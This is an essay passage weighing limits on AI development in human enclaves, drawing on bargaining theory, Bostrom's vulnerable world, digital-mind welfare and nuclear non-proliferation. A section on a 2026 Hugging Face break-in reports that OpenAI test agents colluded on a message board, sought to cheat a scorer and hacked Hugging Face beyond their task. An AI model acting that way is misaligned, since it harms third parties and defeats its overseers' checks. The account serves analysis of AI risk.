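War now would leave the enclave with an expected 0.02, so it would willingly promise to take only 0.1 over the two decades. The civilisation would gain from accepting, since it would get 1.9. But the civilisation would have little reason to trust the promise, because once the enclave was strong it could demand more and nobody could enforce the old terms. An attack made for this reason is a preventive war. One of Goldstein's historical examples is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

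A development limit addresses this by preventing the shift in power. If the enclave's chance of winning stays at 1%, it can't demand any more next decade than it can now, and the civilisation has no reason to attack early. Goldstein similarly proposes that people, who are ahead at present, cap improvements in AI capabilities. A limit might therefore protect the enclave as well as its neighbours, if the civilisation would otherwise attack.

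In the invented example, the civilisation gains from attacking only if it expects the enclave's chance of winning to rise above about 24%. Below that, it would lose more from the damage of war than from sharing. The threshold is lower for less destructive wars, and would be about 4% if war destroyed only 1% of the resources. An overwhelmingly strong civilisation might lose almost nothing in a war, so the prospect of damage would hardly restrain it.

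Goldstein doesn't apply the model to such cases. He restricts it to AI with roughly human-level power, and remarks that strategic models of conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills. Where the gap in power is that large, the enclave's safety depends on whether the civilisation cares about it or feels bound by its promises. We also can't use the model to work out how likely a shift in power is, only what would follow from one.

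The speed and size of a shift in power also matter. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon arguing that rational parties can often keep bargaining through a gradual shift by adjusting the terms. A sudden jump leaves them no time to do this. This is a stronger argument for banning self-improving AI than for banning every strong system, since steady progress by human researchers would leave time to renegotiate. Goldstein also draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who thought the motive for preventive war was much weaker when the rising party had limited room to grow. An enclave with fixed borders and a known energy supply has less room to grow than one that can settle new land.

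Some enclaves would not want to challenge anyone. Research on rising powers, which Goldstein also discusses, suggests that it matters whether a rising power is content with the status quo, and people who left to be let alone may well be content. But their descendants might not be, and the AI they built might have aims of its own.

A limit also creates a commitment problem for the enclave. Giving up any prospect of strong AI makes the enclave easier to coerce later, and the civilisation may be no more able than the enclave to guarantee that it will keep its promises. Goldstein sees the same problem in bargains over an off switch for AI. Agreeing to the switch makes the AI weaker, so it has reason to refuse even when the rest of the deal is good.

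### Mistakes about strength, and arms that look alike

The two sides could also fight because they disagree about their chances. Suppose again that war would destroy a tenth of the resources, and that the civilisation thinks it has a 99% chance of winning while the enclave thinks its own chance is 20%. The civilisation then expects 0.89 of the resources from war, and the enclave expects 0.18. These add up to more than 1, so no peaceful split can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

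Goldstein thinks AI makes such mistakes more likely. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, there is no record of earlier wars between people and AI to learn from, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations. Both sides may also bluff. An enclave that felt threatened might hint at a hidden AI to deter an attack, and provoke one instead. A limit with credible inspection would help, because the civilisation would know what the enclave had. It would help less if the enclave underestimated the civilisation.

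The political scientist Robert Jervis studied a related problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Two states may both want only safety, but the arms that make one safer can make the other less safe, so they arm against each other. Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive arms from offensive ones. A fortress can't cross a border, so a neighbour has little reason to fear it. Where defensive arms are distinctive, peaceful states can show that they are peaceful by buying them. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of arms look the same.

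Advanced AI does badly on the second test, for the same reason that a ban on AI weapons alone is hard to enforce. An AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in the enclave's software could use the same skill to break into its neighbours' software, and changing its task may take only a new instruction. An enclave could build some systems that were plainly defensive, such as shelters or computers with no outside connection. A general-purpose AI with a large computing supply is not plainly defensive, so the enclave's neighbours would have to judge it by what it could do.

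That makes the other test, whether attack has the advantage, more important. If the civilisation could withstand any attack from the enclave, it wouldn't have to know what the enclave's AI was for. Distance would help too, as in kh's scheme of separate galaxies. But if one successful attack could cripple the civilisation, the enclave's peaceful intentions wouldn't reassure it, because it couldn't verify them.

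### When fear of a rival supports a limit

The case for a limit is fairly good soon after a handover. The civilisation's lead may be small enough for an enclave to catch up, it can't yet monitor everyone easily, and it may not know what its own defences can withstand. If the enclave also has enough chips and energy for its AI to improve itself, its power could grow faster than the two sides could renegotiate. A limit would then make a preventive attack less tempting. Most of these conditions are temporary, so they support a limit that the two sides review as the civilisation grows.

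A divided civilisation might have reason to keep the limit for longer. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, because a system at war might not be able to accept delays that would be trivial in peacetime. Greenblatt also makes an exception for AIs caught in an industrial race that they can't coordinate to stop. In those conditions, an enclave's AI could be dangerous without matching the whole civilisation, because it could help one faction defeat another. Each faction would then have reason to stop the others from arming the enclave or seizing what it had built. Soares expects long struggles over resources to be rare, since he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the danger from division would soon pass, along with much of the danger from an enclave, because the winner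 would be very hard to catch up with.

A united civilisation with most of the Sun's energy and effective defences would have little to fear from a rival confined to a small territory. The enclave could not catch up using only the resources of its own land, and the civilisation could watch the enclave's borders for any attempt to expand. The civilisation might still want to limit the enclave's AI because of accidents or weapons that take few resources to build, but the danger of being overtaken would not justify a limit.

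## What harm could an enclave's AI do without any hostile aim?

An enclave with no wish to overtake anyone could still hurt its neighbours by accident, or one resident could use the enclave's AI to make a cheap weapon. The enclave could also mistreat minds it created on its own computers, even if nobody outside was affected. Neither kind of harm depends on the enclave becoming a rival, so either might justify limiting its AI development even when the surrounding civilisation is far ahead.

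### Weapons that almost anyone could make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass would have been enough to make a bomb. In that world, Szilard would have had to tell other physicists why they shouldn't publish, and so spread the secret. A government could close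 physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Eventually extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present condition, in which states can't reliably stop small groups from doing something terrible, no world authority can make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it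 would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A more destructive weapon can threaten everyone even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. Advanced AI could supply the skill that such a team lacked.

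Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. At exactly one in a million, an enclave of 10,000 people would have about a 1% chance of containing such a person, and a thousand enclaves of that size would contain about ten. These people would live somewhere in any case. But a civilisation that watches its own territory could catch them there, whereas an enclave that keeps outside monitors away has to find them itself. (It may be good at this, since neighbours in a small community notice a lot.)

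An enclave's researchers could also cause a catastrophe by mistake, by badly misjudging what a new AI system would do. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to release 6 megatons, and at most 8. It released 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

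The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than before with guns, germs, hacking or anything similar. He also worries about basing policy on very unlikely, extreme cases. Hanson wrote this before AI agents could do skilled work on their own, so past trends may be a poor guide to what a small enclave could do now. His request for evidence is still reasonable when someone proposes to restrict a community permanently.

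Bostrom describes two general remedies, a strong form of world governance and police who can stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. In one version of this policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose recordings AI checks in real time. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He writes that a country that refused such safeguards because it valued privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. An enclave that refused all inspection would be in the same position.

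He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Similarly, an enclave with supplied AI could order new medicines without owning a system that can also design pathogens.

The LessWrong post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* goes further and concludes that a central authority has to get superintelligence first and use its lead to stop everyone else from training their own. It predicts that AI will make possible some offence-dominant weapons, with which an attack costs much less than the defence needed to stop it. Threats of retaliation can restrain two or three powers, the post argues, but they work less well as the number of powers grows. Training also gets cheaper over time, so the longer the world lets AI spread, the more people the authorities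 will later have to watch. Under the post's proposal, other people could use AI once the central authority had restricted its dangerous abilities.

If that is right, an enclave could have supplied AI and nothing more. One cheap weapon that can end civilisation and has no workable defence would be enough for the argument. The author suggests misaligned superintelligence and mirror life (microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise), but doesn't show that defence against either must fail. More generally, defenders have to prepare for every threat, while attackers can pick the weakest spot or release two pandemics at once.

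### How the risk grows with the number of enclaves

Suppose each enclave with advanced AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe for everyone. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one. If the enclaves' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* enclaves causes a catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99999^(100*n*). That is about 1% for ten enclaves and 63% for a thousand. To lower the risk from a thousand enclaves to 1%, each would have to reduce its yearly risk to about 1 in 10 million.

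So the surrounding civilisation could let a few enclaves build AI on terms it couldn't offer to every community that asked. This is awkward for the enclaves, because the more of them there are, the stricter the limits on each would be. The first enclaves might also get a freedom that later ones couldn't have.

The 63% figure depends heavily on assuming independence. The table keeps the average yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 per enclave and changes only how it is spread.

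| How the risk is spread | Ten enclaves, over a century | 1,000 enclaves, over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 1% | 63% |
| 90% chance that no enclave is dangerous, 10% chance that each has a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| All fail together or none does | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One reckless enclave carries all the risk | 1% | 63% |

If nobody knows whether advanced AI is dangerous at all, the enclaves will probably be either all fairly safe or all dangerous. With a thousand enclaves, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 63% to 10%, which is still far too high. If one reckless enclave carries nearly all the risk, the chance stays at 63%, but the neighbours could remove that risk by restricting that enclave and leaving the other 999 alone. They would need to know which one it was, which is a stronger argument for inspection than for a general ban.

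Links between enclaves can also add risk. Enclaves may copy a dangerous design from one another, or their AI systems may communicate in ways nobody planned. The table omits this added risk because it holds each enclave's risk fixed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had assigned them to do this. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

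OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there. On 8 July one agent used the store to set up a message board. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

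Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag, but they believed the scoring program would read their logs and reject a flag they had not obtained in the intended way. To learn how the scorer worked, they looked for other runs of the test on Hugging Face. One agent found working credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents used malicious datasets to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research into cheating. They had attacked Hugging Face to get around a check that OpenAI had never set up.

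The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models.

An enclave that used AI to run farms and hospitals wouldn't give it hacking tasks, and might run far fewer agents. But OpenAI has more security experts than most small communities could employ. We also can't tell from the incident how often such things happen. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI, relied on AI tools they describe as often unreliable to read much of the evidence, and did not study how training had produced the behaviour.

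The attack shows how separate risks can become linked. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% soon joined in. Agents that might have failed harmlessly alone instead shared stolen access and persuaded others to help. If AI systems in different enclaves could find each other in a similar way, a thousand enclaves might pose more danger than they would if their systems stayed isolated.

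### Whether a monopoly would be worse

The agents belonged to one of the world's leading AI developers, so the incident is also a reason not to assume that a central authority would be safe. Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this case more generally in *d/acc*. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier without giving central authorities more power, an approach he calls decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He quotes Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of the opposite approach, and objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". One of his examples is Covid, since research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. He also expects governments to exempt their own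 armed forces from AI safety rules, although he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

Many people seem to share his dislike of monopoly. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, reports on nine Twitter polls that Buterin ran. In each, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group control it, whether a company, a government or an international body. Clark calls the polls extremely unscientific. The polls asked about a monopoly held by humans, whereas people who had lived through a handover would already be facing one held by AI.

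A broader argument for dispersing power is that it makes a society more resilient. When power is dispersed, a society can survive one group's mistake, much as an organism survives losing a cell, but a mistake by an authority that controls everything affects everyone. Even an AI that does exactly what its owner wants is dangerous if the owner is malicious and nobody can resist. Enclaves with their own AI would then be insurance against the surrounding civilisation's values going wrong. Bostrom accepts part of this argument, warning that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, its rulers might never let anyone try an alternative. He doesn't say whether this danger outweighs the benefits.

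The earlier calculation gives a rough way to compare the two dangers. Ten enclaves add about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe over a century, so they are worth having if they reduce the chance of an equally bad monopoly by more than one point. Under the same assumptions, a thousand enclaves would have to reduce it by more than 60 points, which is hard to believe.

A commenter on the LessWrong post makes a blunter case for spreading the means of attack widely. The commenter argues that powerful people exploited the weak whenever they safely could, and that ordinary people gained political influence once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight. The commenter therefore thinks it is good that small groups can hurt large ones, and sees little danger of a handful of people defeating an army. But this argument leaves out weapons that kill huge numbers of bystanders without defeating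 anyone.

The post's author thinks most people would be all right under a monopoly because some of the rulers would care about them. If other rulers tried to get rid of the powerless, the caring ones could threaten to retaliate with their own weapons. This protection, too, relies on threats, though made by sympathetic rulers rather than by the weak themselves. An enclave that accepted this arrangement would need friends inside the surrounding civilisation, and would need them to stay armed.

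Someone who wants a monopoly has to assume that at least one cheap, devastating weapon will have no affordable defence, and that the monopolist won't do something just as bad. Buterin, on the other side, has to assume that good defences will arrive in time for every such weapon. He admits that where attack has the advantage, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone becoming everyone's permanent protector.

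Buterin's main illustration is a pandemic in 2042. Air filters already slow the virus, and about 60% of people follow simple rules, such as wearing a mask when a pocket tester detects it. Together, these measures stop the disease, because an epidemic dies out once each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. A defence like this can work even if many people ignore it, whereas a defence against easy nukes would have to stop nearly every bomb.

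A pathogen wouldn't infect AI systems, so careless biological research in an enclave would mainly threaten other humans, including those in other enclaves. Those people might want a limit more than the surrounding civilisation did, and they could agree on one among themselves.

Defenders may need AI of their own. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready in advance, but adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial services. An enclave with only supplied AI could be blocked in the same way during an attack. A cap could avoid this by allowing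 the enclave to own a moderately capable model, as long as that model could not design the worst weapons.

Buterin would accept some limits. He would start by making people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. In this case, liability would give the surrounding civilisation a reason to secure its own computers before it restricted anyone else's. If that weren't enough, he would prefer a way to shut down 90–99% of the world's computing power for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, which could approve all the chips or none. That would protect small countries, because nobody could switch off only their chips. But a civilisation run by AI could hardly pause most of its own chips, so it would want a limit that applied only to the enclave.

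### Minds made inside an enclave

An enclave might use AI in ways that harm only the AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for wrongs that happen inside a computer. For example, a system built to predict human behaviour might simulate people in enough detail that the simulations are conscious, then delete them without anyone outside noticing.

Researchers have not settled whether a computer program can be conscious, but if some can, conscious programs could be very numerous. Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds might be easy to copy, run much faster than a brain, and feel more intense pleasure and pain than people do. If a tenth of the ten million AI workers in the earlier example could suffer, those workers would outnumber the enclave's 10,000 human inhabitants by a hundred to one. A mind running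 at a thousand times human speed would live through a century in about five weeks, so serious abuse could begin and end between annual inspections.

Distance protects other communities from an enclave's weapons, but it doesn't help minds trapped inside the enclave. kh's warden would leave them there, since it would not interfere even with a vast torture operation. This danger also depends less on how capable the AI is. A capability cap meant to prevent weapons might allow millions of simple minds that could suffer, while forbidding a highly capable tool that feels nothing. So this concern supports a rule about which minds people may create and how they must treat them, and that rule could be separate from a limit on AI development.

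Shulman and Bostrom argue that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. A human enclave could face both dangers itself. If each of the million minds in the example had a vote, the 10,000 humans would lose control of their community. If none did, the humans would rule a large population that had no say in its government.

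### Whether a right to leave is enough

Political philosophers already disagree about whether outsiders may step in when a community treats some of its members badly. Chandran Kukathas defends very wide toleration in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He sees a free society as a collection of groups that tolerate each other, and denies that a central authority may make them all treat their members by liberal standards. In his view, a group may give its children little schooling or arrange their marriages. He argues that people disagree about what justice requires, and that an authority strong enough to correct every group could impose its own mistakes on all of them. He does insist that people must be free to leave, but he thinks they can count as free even when leaving means giving up a great deal.

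His worry applies strongly to an AI civilisation that wanted to protect digital minds. It would decide which programs counted as minds, and could use that power to search every computer in the enclave. If it counted too many programs as minds, it could ban useful tools for no good reason.

Susan Moller Okin thought this kind of toleration abandoned the people who most needed help. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), she argued that many cultures control women mainly at home, where outsiders don't see it, and that the leaders who speak for a group are often older men who benefit from that control. In a 2002 article on rights of exit, she added that girls may find it much harder than boys to leave, because they often get less education, marry earlier and learn from childhood to accept a lesser role. Someone who can't realistically leave also has less influence at home, since nobody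 needs to persuade them to stay.

A digital mind could find it harder than a human to leave an enclave. It can leave only if someone copies its files to another computer and runs them there. Its owners decide whether it learns that a world outside the enclave exists, and they can pause or delete it before it asks to go. They could also train it to want to stay, shaping its wishes more than any human upbringing could. Sending out a copy might not help if the original keeps running in the enclave.

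On its own, a right to leave would therefore do little for such a mind, even by Kukathas's undemanding standard for freedom to leave. To make the right usable, outsiders would have to be able to talk to the minds in private, move those that wanted to go and give them computers to run on. They would also have to judge whether a mind that seemed content had been trained never to complain. This would give outsiders regular access to the enclave's computers.

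An enclave that doesn't want digital minds could avoid most of this by agreeing not to create any that might be conscious. A community that hoped to copy its members' minds into computers would find the agreement harder to accept, because it would forbid the copying. In that community, the right to leave would have to protect the founders' own copies.

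## What does the nuclear non-proliferation bargain show?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons, while more than 180 others have promised not to get them and to accept inspections. It is probably the closest real counterpart to a limit on AI development, and most of the weaker parties accepted it without anyone invading them.

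### The rejected plan of 1946

American officials first proposed something much stricter. The State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 concluded that inspectors could not police nuclear plants owned by rival states. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. The report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material, while states could run safer facilities under licence. Inspectors would not have to judge intentions, because any enrichment plant held by a state would break the rules.

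A state might still seize the authority's plants on its territory. The authority would therefore spread its plants around the world, so that other countries would also have some within reach and could respond.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Neither side trusted the other to do its part later, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

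If an enclave could use only AI supplied by outsiders, those outsiders would hold everything dangerous, much as an international authority would have under the 1946 plan. But that plan would eventually have bound the United States too, and the authority would have answered to its members. A surrounding civilisation that supplied an enclave's AI, by contrast, would keep plenty of its own and might give the enclave no say in how the supplier behaved.

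### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* left nuclear plants under national control and relied on inspection. The treaty text, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out the bargain in a few articles.

| Article | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| II | States without nuclear weapons will not make or acquire them |
| III | Those states accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
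| IV | Every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties that can help others to develop it will do so |
| VI | Every party will negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament |
| X | A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests |

The states without nuclear weapons made a precise promise that inspectors can check, whereas Article VI only requires the nuclear states to negotiate and sets no deadline. The states without weapons initially had one way to press for more, because members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. They lost that leverage in 1995, when members extended the treaty indefinitely.

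Article IV doesn't mention enrichment, so a state can argue that the right to peaceful energy includes the right to make its own fuel, and its opponents can argue that the right covers only the electricity. An enclave with a right to "peaceful AI" would have the same argument with its neighbours over whether it could train the AI itself.

### Whether the treaty restrains anyone

No state has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Only North Korea has left the treaty. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, although more than thirty have explored getting them.

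That record doesn't show that the treaty caused the restraint, because states that don't want a bomb give up the least by joining. Suppose that 80 of 100 states never want a bomb, and all 80 join. Of the 20 that do, 10 join and 10 stay out, and half of each 10 build one. Then 5 of the 90 members get a bomb (under 6%), compared with 5 of the 10 non-members (50%). Membership appears to cut the risk by a factor of nine, although in this example it has no effect on whether any state builds a bomb.

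The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make international commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But the correction depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and a government that readily signs treaties on trade and the sea may still want a bomb because of one particular neighbour.

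Fuhrmann and Lupu summarised 13 earlier quantitative studies, which reached mixed conclusions. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* draws on that summary and examines whether statistics can settle the matter at all. One difficulty is that nearly every state has joined the treaty, which leaves few outsiders to compare. The treaty may also have changed the outsiders' behaviour, for instance by making it harder for them to buy equipment.

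Similar selection occurs in regional agreements. *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* (Fuhrmann and Li, 2008) found that states with conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones. An enclave founded to live without AI would likewise sign a development limit easily. We would learn little from its compliance about whether the limit could restrain a community that badly wanted AI.

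Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the two superpowers colluded like members of a cartel to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which had disrupted their alliances. The superpowers could force a few determined states to comply, but not all states, so they offered terms that most would accept willingly and reserved coercion for the rest. Coe and Vaynman tested this against data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and found support for it. They conclude that the arrangement has substantially reduced the number of nuclear states.

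If that is right, states without nuclear weapons got civilian technology and a promise of disarmament partly because they were hard to coerce. A civilisation that could easily watch and overpower every enclave would have less reason to offer anything. An enclave would do better to settle its terms soon after a handover, while enforcement is still hard.

### How breakout time works

For uranium, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons usually use about 90%. Centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons material.

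Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). If *F* kilograms of feed become *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, the work is *P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), where *p*, *w* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, and V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The table applies this formula to 28 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb. It assumes that the waste is 0.3% uranium-235 and that the centrifuges are old models that each do about 1 SWU a year.

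| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time with 5,060 centrifuges | Time with 1,000 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 6,100 kg | 5,400 SWU | 13 months | over 5 years |
| 3.67% | 740 kg | 1,900 SWU | 4–5 months | 2 years |
| 20% | 130 kg | 510 SWU | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| 60% | 42 kg | 130 SWU | 9 days | 7 weeks |

Almost two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is finished by the time it reaches 3.67%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and about 98% is finished by 60%. A stock of highly enriched uranium therefore matters more than the number of centrifuges. A hidden plant with 1,000 centrifuges is nearly useless to someone starting from natural uranium, but it is a serious danger if its owner has 42 kilograms enriched to 60%.

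The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked on both quantities. For periods of 10 to 15 years, Iran agreed to enrich with no more than 5,060 old centrifuges, to go no higher than 3.67%, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. That much gas contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, well short of the 740 needed, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. By the table's arithmetic that comes to ten or eleven months, plus time to rearrange the machines. The American government's estimate was about a year, up from two or three months before the deal. (Turning the material into a working bomb would take longer.)

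A breakout time is long enough only if others can notice and act within it. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists three things that may make an arms agreement viable: the ability to detect a serious violation, how soon it is detected, and the response. If inspectors need a month to notice a violation and governments need six months to agree on what to do, a breakout time of three months is too short, while a year leaves enough time to act.

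### How the deal with Iran came apart

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran had lost much of what it had bargained for, and in 2019 it began to exceed those limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

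On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

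The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, and inspectors lost their knowledge of the rest of the programme. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and has not said what happened to its stock of highly enriched uranium. In the three months before the November 2026 meeting of the agency's board, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. *One Year In*, a review of Trump's nuclear policy, notes that American intelligence did not assess that Iran had a weapons programme, and that the 2025 strikes made it nearly impossible to account fully for Iran's civilian material.

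A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were hit again. In June the United States and Iran reached an initial agreement to end it. Under the draft described in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. By October it was unclear whether Washington still demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran refuses to send its stock abroad. On 21 November talks were stalled over that stock, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

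Iran and the United States face a commitment problem. If Iran ships out its uranium, it can't easily get it back, whereas the United States can restore sanctions in a day, as it did in 2018. If the United States ends sanctions but leaves the plants and the uranium in place, Iran can return to a breakout time of weeks. It may help if both sides act in small steps, since neither then has to trust the other with much at once. The IAEA has asked for "incremental steps" towards inspection, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

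Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the lost inspections reverses cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran is hardly a neutral judge, and it had restricted inspectors well before the bombing. But a government that expects another attack has a reason to hide what survived the last one, since an inspector's report could help an enemy choose targets. An enclave would have the same worry. It would be more likely to admit inspectors if the surrounding civilisation had promised not to attack inspected sites, and if somebody could punish that civilisation for breaking the promise.

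### Giving up enrichment, and leaving

The United Arab Emirates accepted much stricter limits than Iran did, with far less trouble. In a 2009 agreement with the United States on nuclear trade, it promised not to enrich uranium on its territory or extract plutonium from used fuel, the other route to a bomb. It then hired a South Korean group to build four reactors at Barakah, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity, and signed fuel contracts with six foreign companies. The 2009 agreement also lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives a better deal to another non-nuclear state in the Middle East.

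The Emirates had no enrichment plant when it gave up the option to enrich, so nobody lost a job. It was also rich, friendly with Washington and able to buy from several countries. An enclave that agreed to a limit before building anything would be in a similar position if it also had more than one supplier. The clause about better terms would be worth copying where there are several enclaves, because otherwise the first to agree would risk getting the worst deal.

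Supply can still fail for political reasons, and fuel banks exist to cover that. The IAEA has kept one in Kazakhstan since 2019, with about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fuel a large reactor for around three years. A state can buy from it if its normal supply breaks down for reasons that are neither commercial nor technical, as long as the agency has found no breach of the state's safeguards agreement. A reactor keeps running for a year or more on the fuel already inside it. AI that runs on a provider's computers could stop within seconds, so an enclave couldn't rely on a reserve that took weeks to release.

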